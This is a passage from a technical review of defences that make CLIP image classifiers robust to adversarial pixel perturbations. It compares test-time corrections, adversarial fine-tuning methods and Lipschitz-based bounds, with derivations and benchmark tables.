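The table also makes the step size of seven look less extreme. As a straight-line step grows, the direction of the result approaches that of the mean drift, so the rotation levels off. For the first image, a step of three gives 103°, seven gives 116°, and no step would exceed 124°. This fits tests of the November 2025 defence, which found little difference between step sizes of three and above, although its threshold mattered a great deal. AGC's step factor multiplies an angle, so its rotation doesn't level off and the factor needs more careful tuning.

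### Which alterations make good anchors

Before choosing a change of perspective, Li and colleagues compared many kinds of augmentation, the usual term for such alterations. For each kind, they measured how quickly the margin of an attacked image begins to grow as its embedding moves towards the altered copy. If t_y is the correct class text and t_j the wrong class text most similar to the attacked image, this first-order gain is

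u·(t_y − t_j).

The gain was averaged over weak, medium and strong versions of each augmentation whose strength could vary. Across augmentations, the gain correlated strongly and positively with robust accuracy on three CLIP encoders. A random change of perspective consistently had the highest gain, so AGC uses it for every dataset.

This is the main evidence that Li and colleagues give for a geometric explanation, and part of it follows from the definitions. Substituting the formula for u turns the gain into

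[a·(t_y − t_j) − cos θ × z·(t_y − t_j)] / sin θ,

where a is now the altered copy. For an attacked image with a margin of −0.10 and a copy 56° away, the gain is positive as soon as the copy's margin against the same rival is above −0.056. The gain therefore rises with the copy's own margin. An augmentation scores well largely by producing copies that CLIP classifies better than the attacked image, and one would expect such an augmentation to yield higher robust accuracy even if nobody had drawn a geodesic.

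The calculation also needs the true class, which isn't available when the defence is in use, so Li and colleagues use the calculation only to choose the augmentation in advance. Each point in the correlation represents a type of augmentation, not an image or a model. The result therefore helps a designer decide how to make the augmented copies, but it doesn't indicate which images can be corrected or whether one CLIP model is more robust than another.

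The correlation does show that the ranking of augmentations carries over between encoders and datasets. In other experiments, the choice of augmentation also mattered, mostly for clean images. When Liu and colleagues used one type of alteration at a time and always took the long step, robust accuracy varied only from 82.4 to 91.2 per cent. Clean accuracy ranged from 24.1 per cent with fewer colour levels to 55.7 with JPEG compression, with noise at 36.1 and crops and flips at 53.0. Plain CLIP scored 60.6. The poor result for noise fits the loss of clean accuracy that Malik and colleagues measured for AOM. Colour changes seem especially unsuitable. In a test of the November 2025 defence on five datasets, copies that differed only in colour gave a robust accuracy of 2.7 per cent, compared with 76.6 for flips and rotations.

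The groups disagree about whether to mix types of alteration. When Li and colleagues added other types to the change of perspective, keeping the number of copies at 64, robust accuracy on Caltech101 fell clearly. They suggest that different alterations pull in inconsistent directions. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a mixture of all five types reached 92.1 per cent on attacked images, slightly better than the best single type, and raised clean accuracy to 58.9 per cent. One difference is that DBD discards the half of the embeddings with the least confident predictions, which may remove most of the inconsistent ones. DBD's step also doesn't shrink when the copies are inconsistent, as long as they stay above the threshold.

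### AGC's results and costs

Li and colleagues tested AGC on eight datasets, including pets, cars, aircraft, textures and satellite images. They attacked the images using projected gradient descent with 100 steps and a budget of 4/255, which reduced plain CLIP's average accuracy to zero on all three encoders. For comparison, they averaged CLIP's predictions over copies warped in the same way, without any rotation.

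| Encoder | Clean accuracy, CLIP (%) | Clean accuracy, AGC (%) | Robust accuracy, averaged predictions (%) | Robust accuracy, AGC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 57.4 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 82.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 61.4 | 60.7 | 42.7 | 91.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 69.1 | 68.8 | 52.9 | 93.4 |

The comparison with averaged predictions is the most informative, because both methods use the same kind of copies. Averaging disrupts the perturbation and gives a robust accuracy of 40 to 53 per cent. This matches TTP, the best of the earlier defences in these tests, which reached 39.7, 43.0 and 51.6 per cent on the three encoders. AGC's rotation roughly doubles the accuracy achieved by averaging, so its advantage does not come from averaging alone.

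The results vary by dataset. With ViT-B/32, robust accuracy was 97.9 per cent on Caltech101 but 56.1 on aircraft. Most of the loss in clean accuracy came from the satellite images, where clean accuracy fell from 35.8 to 30.0 per cent with the same encoder. Li and colleagues separately tested a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, on which average robust accuracy was 70.6 per cent, compared with 46.2 for TTP. The correction therefore also works on this convolutional encoder, though less well than on Vision Transformers.

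AGC's adaptive step appears to come close to the best fixed step for both clean and attacked images. On Caltech101, the best fixed step for clean images gave a clean accuracy of 92.4 per cent, and a different fixed step, the best for attacked images, gave a robust accuracy of 99.1 per cent. AGC reached 92.2 and 97.9 per cent with a single rule. But Li and colleagues chose the values 0.45 and 2.25 by searching for the best combination of clean and robust accuracy on Caltech101, pets and human actions, three of the eight test datasets, so the scores on those three may be slightly optimistic. The same settings still gave large improvements on the other five, so tuning can't explain the overall result. Liu and colleagues avoided most of this problem by setting DBD's threshold and step on ImageNet alone.

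AGC is also fast. On an A100, a powerful graphics processor, it took 0.0091 seconds per image, compared with 0.0057 for plain CLIP. TTP, which computes gradients once it suspects an attack, took 0.097 seconds on attacked images and 0.0060 on clean ones. R-TPT, which adjusts the class texts for every image, took 0.27 seconds. AGC's time is low partly because the A100 can embed many copies at once. The encoder must still process 33 images instead of one, so the defence could take considerably longer on a smaller device or a busy server. Fewer copies might be enough, since accuracy changed little when Li and colleagues varied the number.

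## The case that the encoder's sensitivity to pixels decides robustness

While AGC tries to reverse the rotation that a perturbation causes in an embedding, a third group of researchers tries to limit that rotation. They think a wide angle to the decision boundary protects an image only if the encoder can't turn a tiny change in the pixels into an equally wide rotation. They retrain the image encoder so that the embeddings of attacked images stay close to where the embeddings of the clean images were.

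### Angle divided by sensitivity

Let A be an image's angle to the decision boundary, z(x) the normalised embedding of image x, and δ a perturbation. A Lipschitz constant L is an upper limit on how far the output moves per unit of change in the input. If the output is a position on the sphere, this means

angle between z(x) and z(x + δ) ≤ L‖δ‖.

The predicted class can change only if the embedding rotates by at least A. Whenever ‖δ‖ is smaller than A/L, the rotation is smaller than A and the class stays the same. Hence

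smallest perturbation that changes the class ≥ A/L.

In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen prove this for any way of measuring distance in the two spaces, though they call the theorem "somewhat trivial". Their theorem is about prototype classifiers, which assign an input to the class of the nearest stored example. CLIP classifies images this way, with the class texts as prototypes, so the theorem covers it too.

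Suppose two hypothetical encoders both place the image from earlier 2.7° from the boundary. The first rotates an embedding by at most 0.5° for each step of 1/255 by which the pixel values may change. The image is therefore safe up to at least 2.7/0.5, or 5.4 steps, so no attack with a budget of 4/255 can succeed. The second encoder can rotate an embedding by up to 30° per step, so the same calculation guarantees safety only up to 0.09 steps. If it rotates the embedding that quickly towards the rival class, an attack with a budget of 1/255 is enough.

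A robust encoder and a fragile one could produce the same embedding for every clean image in a test set, because the set is finite and the encoders can differ on images outside it. They would then have the same clean accuracy, modality gap, margins and angles, so no statistic computed from clean embeddings alone could tell them apart.

The value of L depends on how one measures the change in pixels. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by one step (1/255) moves the image a straight-line distance of 1.52. An encoder with L = 1 can move an embedding at most as far as the image moves, so this change could rotate the example image's embedding by up to 1.52 radians, or 87°. To protect that image against every perturbation with a budget of 1/255, L would have to be about 0.031.

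### Why the guarantee is usually weak

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen note that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no fast general method is known. Practical methods instead compute an upper bound, such as the product of the constants of all layers. If each of twelve blocks stretches distances by at most a factor of 3, the product is 531,441. This usually overestimates L, because the change that one block stretches most is rarely the one that the next block stretches most. Dividing 2.7° by such a large number gives a result too small to be useful, even if the encoder is fairly stable.

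A constant that holds for all images must hold even where the encoder is most sensitive, which may be on an image of static that no user would submit. A local constant covers only the images within the perturbation budget of one photograph, so it is usually smaller and measures the encoder's sensitivity to changes an attacker could make to that photograph.

Even a local constant counts rotation in every direction, while only rotation towards a rival class does any harm. To include the direction, one can work with the margin g itself. Write x_i for the pixel values and suppose that each may change by at most ε. To a first approximation, the margin can fall by ε times the sum of its slopes, ignoring their signs, so

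smallest harmful ε ≈ g / Σ_i |∂g/∂x_i|.

The distance between the class texts, which turned the margin into an angle, cancels because it divides both the top and the bottom of the fraction. The result depends only on the margin and how steeply it changes with the pixels. The example image has a margin of 0.03, so changing each of its 150,528 pixel values by one step is enough to remove the margin if each change lowers it by an average of two ten-millionths. This estimate ignores curvature and is not a guarantee, but it explains how an invisible perturbation can have such a large effect.

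Lowering the sensitivity isn't enough either. An encoder that gives every image the same embedding has L = 0 but can't classify anything. Training that makes an encoder less sensitive also tends to push the classes closer together, so robustness improves only if L shrinks faster than the angles between classes.

### Training the encoder to move less

Adversarial fine-tuning reduces the rotation directly. During training, an attack looks for the perturbation within the budget that does most damage to the current encoder, and the training step then adjusts the encoder to limit that damage. Mao and colleagues applied this to CLIP in 2022 with TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). If c_k is the cosine similarity between the attacked image and the text of class k, and y is the correct class, the loss for one image is

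TeCoA loss = max over δ of −log [ exp(c_y) / Σ_k exp(c_k) ].

TeCoA trains on ImageNet images and class texts, and it keeps the text embeddings fixed. It therefore penalises a rotation of an image embedding only if the rotation makes the correct ImageNet class less probable. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that this can badly distort the embeddings with respect to classes outside ImageNet.

Their own method, FARE (2024), uses no texts or labels. Let f be the encoder in training and f₀ the original CLIP encoder, both before normalisation. The loss is

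FARE loss = max over δ of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖².

The maximum in FARE's loss includes the unperturbed image. If the loss for an image is at most r², the new encoder's clean and attacked embeddings of it all lie within r of the original embedding, so the attacked embeddings lie within 2r of the new clean one. FARE therefore limits how far an attack can move an embedding while keeping the old layout.

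Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that moving an image's raw embedding by a distance d changes its cosine similarity to any text by at most 2d divided by the embedding's original length. For ViT-B/32, Levi and Gilboa's measurements imply a typical length of about 10. A shift of 0.07 would then change each similarity by at most 0.014, too little to overturn a margin of 0.03.

This makes FARE the closest real counterpart to the two imaginary encoders. Its training keeps the layout of the clean embeddings roughly the same and mainly changes how far attacks can move them. If the layout alone determined robustness, FARE should improve it very little.

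Two later methods also reshape the embedding space during adversarial training. *Robustifying Zero-Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment* (Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, 2025) aligns whole groups of embeddings, and *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges classes as a tree in hyperbolic space. The second paper compares all these methods on ViT-B/32, fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet and 14 other datasets. The comparison also includes PMG-FT, which adds two terms to TeCoA to keep the encoder close to the original CLIP. The table gives average accuracies, with the same budget in training and testing.

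| Method | Clean accuracy, budget 1/255 (%) | Robust accuracy, budget 1/255 (%) | Clean accuracy, budget 4/255 (%) | Robust accuracy, budget 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.6 | 38.9 | 37.7 | 14.8 |
| PMG-FT | 57.4 | 39.7 | 37.8 | 17.0 |
| FARE | 59.7 | 37.9 | 38.0 | 16.6 |
| Subspace alignment | 61.7 | 43.9 | 38.5 | 18.4 |
| Hyperbolic hierarchy | 62.1 | 44.3 | 38.8 | 19.0 |

Plain CLIP has a clean accuracy of 64.9 per cent and a robust accuracy of 7.2 per cent at a budget of 1/255. FARE raises robust accuracy more than fivefold and is designed to leave the clean embeddings unchanged. This is strong evidence that the encoder's sensitivity to pixels matters a great deal for robustness.

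TeCoA's advantage over FARE in robust accuracy is confined to ImageNet, the dataset used for training. TeCoA scores 41.5 per cent there and FARE scores 29.8, but their averages over the other 14 datasets are 38.7 and 38.5. FARE's clean accuracy is seven points higher, averaged over all 15 datasets.

At the larger budget, training against perturbations of 4/255 lowers clean accuracy by about 26 points for every method, and fewer than one in five attacked images is classified correctly. Making the encoder that much less sensitive evidently removes many of the distinctions between classes. These robust accuracies aren't comparable with the much higher ones for the angular corrections, because here the attacker has full access to the fine-tuned encoder.

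Robust accuracy also depends on how the models are trained. In their paper on bidirectional prompting, Liu and colleagues trained TeCoA and FARE for five epochs with a two-step attack and measured robust accuracies of only 18.9 and 14.0 per cent on ImageNet at a budget of 1/255. Differences of a point or two between methods are therefore hard to interpret unless the same group trained all the models in the same way.

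Schlarmann and colleagues found further support outside classification. They replaced the image encoder of the language model LLaVA with a larger FARE encoder trained at a budget of 4/255, and left the rest unchanged. The average score on two captioning and two question-answering datasets fell from 76.2 to 65.0 on clean images, but rose from 1.0 to 26.3 on images attacked at that budget. LLaVA doesn't compare the image with a set of class texts, so a better arrangement of class texts can't explain the gain. The fine-tuning used about 0.2 per cent as much computation as training CLIP.

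Still, adversarial fine-tuning changes more than the encoder's sensitivity. Liu and colleagues compared the internal representations of fine-tuned encoders with those of the original, layer by layer. The similarity dropped in the middle layers, from block 4 to block 8, and dropped further with a larger training budget. FARE's clean accuracy is also five points below CLIP's, so some of its clean embeddings must have moved.

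### Measured shifts

The bound requires the largest shift that any permitted perturbation can cause. Random noise is easier to apply, but it measures something else. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, add uniform noise n to an image and compute the relative drift of its raw embedding,

drift = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.

Their test-time defence treats an image as attacked if noise of up to 4/255 produces a drift below 0.2, since attacked images react unusually little to weak noise. They chose this threshold using clean images, which suggests that a clean embedding usually drifts by at least a fifth of its length. A drift of 0.2 can rotate an embedding by up to 11.5°, more than four times the example image's angle to the boundary.

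CLIP can still classify such a noisy image correctly, because a random drift of this size would typically move the embedding only 0.009 towards the boundary, about a fifth of the way. Average drift under noise is therefore a poor substitute for L, especially since the images that drift least include those that a small perturbation has pushed into the wrong class.

Liu and colleagues measured how far embeddings shift under a real attack. Their method keeps both of CLIP's encoders frozen and trains small networks that connect them. One network turns the class texts into extra inputs for the image encoder, and another uses the resulting image embedding to adjust the texts. On a dataset of textures, attacked with a budget of 1/255, the distance between the clean and attacked embeddings was smaller than in plain CLIP for most images, and its median and variance were also lower. They interpret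 this as a smaller local Lipschitz constant around natural images.

That interpretation is reasonable, but the reduced shift probably explains only part of the robustness, because the method also combines predictions from several altered copies of each image. On textures, at a budget of 4/255, the same trained model's robust accuracy rose from 10.3 per cent with one copy to 47.2 per cent with four, although the encoder and its sensitivity hadn't changed.

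Their theory leaves the pixel sensitivity open as well. They prove that a perturbation δ can move the final embedding by at most

L_x‖δ‖ / (1 − q),

where q measures how strongly the feedback between texts and image amplifies a change, and L_x is the sensitivity of the image encoder to pixels. They estimate q at about 0.0001, so the feedback adds almost nothing to the shift. The limit is then practically L_x‖δ‖, as it would be without any feedback, and they assume that L_x exists without measuring it.

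In the subspace study, Dong and colleagues plot two distances from each clean ImageNet embedding, one to its attacked version and the other to attacked versions of altered copies. The difference between these distances grows with the attack budget for TeCoA but stays smaller with subspace alignment, which means that subspace alignment treats altered copies more like the original image. The comparison doesn't measure L, because two large distances can also have a small difference.

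### Shaping the embedding space during adversarial training

Subspace alignment and the hyperbolic hierarchy both beat FARE by about six points of robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 1/255. Their inventors attribute the gain to geometry. If they are right, the layout of the embeddings adds robustness beyond what lower sensitivity to pixels provides.

Subspace alignment makes 20 altered copies of each training image and 20 rewordings of each class text. Instead of matching one image with one text, it matches the main directions in which the two groups vary. It first computes a matrix Σ for each group that records this variation, scaled so that its eigenvalues add up to 1, and transforms it into

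ψ(Σ) = I − (I − Σ)^η,

where I is the identity matrix and η a whole number. An eigenvalue λ of Σ becomes 1 − (1 − λ)^η. If η is large, this is close to 1 for directions with substantial variation and stays close to 0 for those with almost none, so ψ approximately marks the subspace that the group occupies. The distance between two groups is the straight-line distance between their transformed matrices.

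Training pulls the subspace of an image's copies towards the subspace of its class texts, and pushes it away from the subspaces of other classes and of negated texts such as "This is not a photo of a lion". A further term pulls the subspaces of attacked images and texts towards those of clean images and texts. This term is designed to reduce sensitivity, so the method combines both approaches.

Two versions that Dong and colleagues trained without this term reached robust accuracies of 41.2 and 42.5 per cent, compared with 43.9 for the full method and 38.9 for TeCoA. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on explicitly pulling attacked subspaces back. But both versions were still trained on attacked images, and on many altered copies of each, which could make the encoder less sensitive anyway.

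Another comparison by Dong and colleagues comes closer to isolating the geometry, because it changes only how the distance between groups is measured. Robust accuracy was 40.9 per cent when they compared the matrices Σ directly, 43.9 with approximate subspaces and 42.4 with exact subspaces. They attribute the drop from approximate to exact subspaces to unstable gradients. So the choice of distance changes robust accuracy by up to three points, but part of that comes from how easily the network can be trained. They don't report the clean-to-attacked distance for each version, so lower sensitivity could explain the rest.

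Attacks on earlier robust encoders succeed more often when they target a broad category, such as "carnivore" instead of "wolf", because the encoders' training covers only the specific classes. The hyperbolic method of Dong and colleagues therefore places the classes in a Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space in which distances grow without limit near the edge. Broad categories belong near the centre and specific ones near the edge, like a tree that branches outwards. Training then uses perturbations that attack all levels of the tree at once.

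Their theoretical argument is that margins in this space can become infinitely wide near the edge, while those of a Euclidean classifier can't. The formula gives a less impressive result for typical CLIP similarities. For an image with similarity c to its own class text and c′ to a rival, with all embeddings at the edge of the ball, the margin tends to

(λ/√r) log [ (1 − c′)/(1 − c) ],

where λ and r are positive constants. It is infinite only if c = 1, when the image points in exactly the same direction as its class text. With the earlier similarities of 0.28 and 0.25, and both constants set to 1, it is log(0.75/0.72), or 0.04. The Euclidean formula gives 0.06 for the same image. Fine-tuning changes the similarities, but an image would have to come very close to its text before the hyperbolic margin became large.

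The wide margins also don't directly affect the final predictions. At test time, Dong and colleagues follow the earlier methods and choose the class by cosine similarity, which the mapping into the ball leaves unchanged because it alters only an embedding's length. Any benefit must therefore come through the trained weights, which determine the angles between embeddings and how far an attack can rotate them.

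Their ablations compare hyperbolic with Euclidean training under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. TeCoA had a robust accuracy of 37.6 per cent. Adding the broad categories in Euclidean space raised it to 38.2, and the complete hyperbolic method reached 42.7. The complete method also includes extra loss terms that control where embeddings lie, so hyperbolic geometry doesn't account for the whole gain. Without those terms, the hyperbolic version scored 40.6, which roughly halves its lead over the Euclidean one.

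The choice of training attack had an effect of similar size. When the training perturbations targeted only the specific classes and the rest of the hyperbolic method stayed the same, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 40.2 per cent instead of 42.7. Dong and colleagues didn't measure how far attacks moved the embeddings here either. To separate layout from sensitivity, they would need to report the angle to the boundary on clean images and the rotation under attack for each version. If hyperbolic training widened the angles while the rotation stayed the same, the layout would explain the improvement.

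### Changing the boundary and the encoder separately

The experiments in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* vary the two factors independently, though on much smaller networks than CLIP. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen trained convolutional encoders on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. For half of the models they added a penalty on sensitivity. It compares each training image x with a noisy neighbour y and adds to the loss

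max( 0, ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖² ),

where L is now the constant they want the encoder to have. They then froze each encoder and attached three classifiers to it in turn: a linear layer, a support vector machine (a linear classifier that maximises the margin) and a prototype classifier. Models that share an encoder have exactly the same sensitivity and differ only in where their boundaries lie.

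On digits, under projected gradient descent with a budget of 51/255, the prototype classifier with a penalised encoder kept 53 per cent accuracy, while all models without the penalty fell to almost zero. The penalty's benefit was much smaller on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, needed an average change of 0.194 against the prototype classifier with or without the penalty.

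The choice of classifier often mattered more, and Khan, Gehring and Paaßen conclude that it was the dominant factor in their study. On the same encoders, prototype classifiers generally withstood moderate and large attacks better than the two linear classifiers. This contradicts the idea that sensitivity alone decides robustness, but it fits the bound, which depends as much on the distance to the decision boundary as on L. Some of the difference may come from the attacks, which used a different loss function for the prototype classifiers and may have worked less well on them.

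The penalty also often failed to bring sensitivity down to its target. With a target of L = 0.032, the average stretch on CIFAR-10 was 0.081, and 95 per cent of the sampled pairs exceeded the target. These figures understate the true constant, because random neighbours seldom lie in the direction of greatest stretch. Increasing the penalty's weight a hundredfold reduced the average stretch from 0.200 to 0.034, but clean accuracy fell from 78 to 67 per cent. On the ImageNet classes, the same increase reduced clean accuracy from 76 to 31 per cent.

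Part of the lower stretch could simply reflect smaller outputs. These embeddings aren't normalised, so an encoder can satisfy the penalty by making all its outputs ten times smaller, which shrinks the distances to the boundary by the same factor and leaves robustness unchanged. Measuring rotation on the sphere rules out this shortcut. One could also run a cleaner version of the experiment with CLIP by keeping a fine-tuned image encoder fixed and changing only the class texts, which moves the boundaries without affecting L.

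## Does robustness to embedding noise carry over to adversarial images?

Adversarial fine-tuning limits how far an attack can move an embedding. Chowers and colleagues instead leave the encoder unchanged and make CLIP's labels more stable when noise disturbs the class texts. They list adversarial attacks among the weaknesses that their theory should help to explain, along with reworded captions, altered images and spurious correlations. But their theorem is about random noise in the texts, and they don't test attacked images. Image attacks differ in two important ways. The attacker chooses the direction of the change, and the attack moves the image while the texts stay where they are.

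### Random and aimed displacement

In 512 dimensions, a random shift of length r typically has a component of r/√512, or about 0.044r, along any direction fixed in advance. The embedding of the example image from earlier is 2.7° from the decision boundary, so its class changes once it moves 0.047 towards that boundary. An attacker who could move the embedding freely would need a shift of only about 0.05. A random shift would have to be about 1.1 long for its typical component along that direction to be as large. Even at that length, only about one in six random shifts would cross the boundary, because half move the embedding away from it and many of the rest fall short.

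| Length of the random shift | Typical movement towards or away from the boundary | Chance of changing the class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.002 | Practically zero |
| 0.25 | 0.011 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.022 | 1.6 per cent |
| 1.1 | 0.049 | 16 per cent |
| 2 | 0.088 | 30 per cent |

A random shift of length 0.5 leaves the image's class unchanged in 98 of 100 trials, but a shift a tenth as long changes the class if it points in the right direction. A real attacker can only move the embedding by changing pixels, and may not be able to produce exactly that direction. However, even a shift 60° away from it changes the class at a length of only 0.095.

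Testing image embeddings with added noise gives some information about adversarial attacks. With two classes and a fixed noise strength, the chance of an error depends only on the embedding's angle to the boundary, so an image that withstands more noise is also farther from the boundary. But these tests don't measure how far a change in the pixels would rotate the embedding, because noise added to an embedding bypasses the encoder. Adding noise to the text embeddings is even less informative, because when CLIP ranks texts by straight-line distance, the effect of the noise also depends on how far the image is from the texts. Closing the gap between image and text embeddings changes that distance.

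### Closing the gap leaves attacked images misclassified

Theorem 3.5 says that shifting all class texts by the same vector doesn't change clean predictions if the vector is perpendicular to the differences between the texts. The same algebra covers attacked images. Let t_i and t_j be any two class texts, v the shift, and z′ any image embedding at all. Then

‖z′ − t_i − v‖² − ‖z′ − t_j − v‖²

= ‖z′ − t_i‖² − ‖z′ − t_j‖² + 2v·(t_i − t_j)

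= ‖z′ − t_i‖² − ‖z′ − t_j‖²,

because v·(t_i − t_j) is zero. Whichever text was nearer before the shift is nearer afterwards, and nothing in the calculation requires z′ to come from a clean image. Every perturbation that fooled CLIP before the gap was closed therefore still fools it, and into the same wrong class. Every perturbation that failed still fails. Robust accuracy is the same at any perturbation budget.

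Suppose an attack leaves an image with a similarity of 0.26 to the correct text and 0.27 to a rival. The squared distances are 1.48 and 1.46. If closing the gap lowers both by 0.6, they become 0.88 and 0.86. The image is now much closer to both texts, but it is still closer to the rival.

The decision boundary doesn't move either. It consists of the image embeddings z for which z·(t_i − t_j) is zero. This condition doesn't involve v, so the example image is still 2.7° from being misclassified. The benefit in Theorem 3.4 arises because noisy texts tilt the boundary, and a tilt matters less to an image near the texts, but an attack on the image doesn't move the boundary.

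The proof needs several conditions:

- The shift is exactly perpendicular to every difference between the class texts in use.
- All the texts receive the same shift and are otherwise fixed and free of noise.
- The image encoder is unchanged.
- The system predicts the class of the nearest text.

Even under these conditions, rescaling the shifted text embeddings to length one and using cosine similarity might slightly change the measured robust accuracy. Rescaling multiplies all differences between scores by the same factor, much as a change of temperature does. The same perturbations remain harmful, but a gradient-based attack might become better or worse at finding them.

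### Where closing the gap can still help

Chowers and colleagues could fairly reply that they claim only that outputs are more stable when the embeddings are perturbed, and that such perturbations happen in practice. For example, systems store rounded embeddings and users reword prompts.

Whether closing the gap helps depends on which embeddings contain the error, though. If a system rounds only the image being classified, the rounded image is just another z′, and an exactly perpendicular shift of the texts can't affect its label. The improvement that Chowers and colleagues measured after rounding both images and texts must therefore depend on the errors in the texts. In a search engine that stores rounded image embeddings and receives text queries, the errors are in the candidates, so closing the gap can help if the engine ranks candidates by straight-line distance.

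The proof also doesn't cover attacks on the texts. In the example, the image is 1.200 from its own class text and 1.225 from the rival, so someone who could edit the stored embeddings would only have to move the rival text 0.025 closer. Lowering both squared distances by 0.6 raises this to 0.032. Closing the gap thus gives some protection even against a targeted change, provided the change is to a text embedding and the system uses straight-line distance. If the attacker changes the words of a text instead, the text encoder returns another vector of length one, and the shift affects the result only if the new text has a different component along v.

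An inexact shift can change predictions for attacked images, but it doesn't protect all classes. Suppose v·t is 0.01 larger for "frog" than for "dog". The shift then raises every dog image's margin against "frog" by 0.01 and lowers every frog image's margin against "dog" by the same amount. If the example image shows a dog, its angle to the boundary grows from 2.7° to 3.6°. For a frog image that also started 2.7° from that boundary, the angle shrinks to 1.8°. Robust accuracy may rise or fall depending on which errors were more common, as clean accuracy did when Liang and colleagues shifted embeddings along the raw gap vector.

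The proof also doesn't cover models retrained to have a smaller gap. Retraining changes the encoder, so the angles between classes and its sensitivity to pixel changes can shift along with the gap.

### What rewording does to the theorem

Rewording disturbs the texts, but as mentioned earlier, the resulting noise is strongly correlated across coordinates, which Theorem 3.4 doesn't allow. To measure the correlation, Chowers and colleagues took each template's differences from the "a photo of a" embeddings and computed their covariance matrix C across the ImageNet classes. They then measured how much of C lies off the diagonal:

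d(C) = ‖C − diag(C)‖ / ‖C‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Independent coordinates would give 0, and nearly complete correlation would give a value close to 1. Over more than 400 templates, d(C) ranged from about 0.945 to 0.965 for CLIP ViT-B/16 and from about 0.970 to 0.985 for SigLIP.

With 1,000 class names and 512 coordinates, independent noise would give about 0.58 on this measure rather than zero, because small chance correlations add up over roughly 260,000 off-diagonal entries. The measured values are far higher, so the noise clearly violates the theorem's assumption.

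Chowers and colleagues' explanation is that replacing "a photo of a" with "an image of" makes the same change to every prompt, so the embeddings should all move in a similar way. If they all moved by exactly the same vector, an image's cosine similarity to every class would change by the same amount, and its predicted class would stay the same. Only the part of the movement that differs between classes can change predictions. C describes that part because it is calculated after subtracting the average movement.

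Correlation alone wouldn't make closing the gap useless, since correlated noise can still vary along the gap. The location of the noise is the bigger problem. For noise with covariance C, a shift v improves robustness if it lowers the variance of the disturbance. With y again as the image's position relative to the texts' midpoint, Chowers and colleagues write this condition as

2vᵀCy + vᵀCv < 0.

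Rewording noise lies almost entirely in the subspace along which the texts vary. If it lay there completely, Cv would be zero for every v perpendicular to that subspace, and both terms would vanish. The algorithm only allows perpendicular shifts, so the theory predicts that closing the gap has no effect on this noise. But accuracy on reworded answers rose in the experiments, which suggests that the shift corrected the bias between answers discussed earlier. Correcting such a bias gives no reason to expect robustness to adversarial images.

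### Projection onto the class texts

COLA, the test-time defence that projects attacked images onto a subspace spanned by class descriptions, raises a similar question. Let P be the projection onto a subspace that contains every class text. For an image embedding x and a class text t,

(Px)·t = x·(Pt) = x·t,

since a vector already in the subspace doesn't change when projected onto it. As noted earlier, the projection therefore raises all the image's cosine similarities by the same factor, and the most similar text stays the same.

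In arguing for COLA, Zhu and colleagues divide the displacement caused by an attack into a part inside the text subspace and a part perpendicular to it. COLA's projection removes the perpendicular part, which they regard as distortion without meaning. But that part has a dot product of zero with every class text, so it can't have changed the ranking. The error came from the part inside the subspace, all of which the projection keeps.

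Zhu and colleagues prove that the projection increases the margin of their classifier. The proof uses the equality above and assumes that the image is at least as similar to the correct class as to its rival. A successful attack violates that assumption. If the attacked image has similarities of 0.26 to the correct text and 0.27 to the rival, and the projection halves the length of its embedding, the similarities become 0.52 and 0.54, which doubles the rival's lead. The projection also returned the similarity between attacked images and their correct texts to its original level, but this is little evidence of robustness because similarity to the wrong texts rises by the same factor.

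In practice COLA keeps only 256 directions, so the projection can change some rankings. To see how much it contributes, Zhu and colleagues compared plain CLIP with two versions of optimal transport, one using the projection and one without it. For the ImageNet variants under the Carlini-Wagner attack, robust accuracies were:

| Version | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 3.3 |
| Optimal transport without projection | 30.7 |
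| Optimal transport with projection | 33.0 |

The projection accounts for 2.3 of the 29.7 points gained, or about 8 per cent. Its share was also small under projected gradient descent. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the image copies from that of the class descriptions or the transport step. In another test, robust accuracy increased with the number of image copies and levelled off at about five, which is consistent with cropping and resizing disrupting the perturbation.

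Zhu and colleagues also varied the number of directions that the projection keeps. Clean and robust accuracy rose on both Caltech101 and ImageNet as they kept more directions, with little gain beyond 200. If removing directions filtered out the attack, robust accuracy should peak at some smaller number. The 50,000 ImageNet descriptions probably span the whole embedding space, in which case keeping every direction would leave the embeddings unchanged.

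### Direct tests of gap size and adversarial accuracy

No published experiment appears to measure CLIP's adversarial accuracy before and after a shift that closes the gap, or to compare the two quantities across a range of models. The proof settles the question for an exactly perpendicular shift, but the question remains open for differences between models.

Ordinary CLIP models would be difficult to compare because nearly all of them fail on adversarial images. With an attack budget of 1/255, Zhu and colleagues measured average robust accuracies across nine datasets of 2.4 per cent for ViT-B/32, 0.8 per cent for ViT-B/16 and 3.5 per cent for ViT-L/14. These differences are too small to relate to other properties of the models, and the encoders also differ in size and patch size. The smallest perturbation that changes each image's predicted class would be a better measure, because it still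 varies when robust accuracy is close to zero.

A better comparison would use two models that differ mainly in their gap. Mager and colleagues' fine-tuned models come close, since swapping a few embeddings between images and texts closed most of the gap without lowering zero-shot accuracy. Attacking both versions would be a useful test if one also measured how far the attacks rotated the embeddings.

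Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Dong, Koniusz, Qu and Ong, *Stabilizing Modality Gap & Lowering Gradient Norms Improve Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of VLMs*. Judging by its title, the paper combines two changes. Lower gradient norms mean lower sensitivity to the input, so an improvement from both changes together wouldn't show that the gap was responsible.

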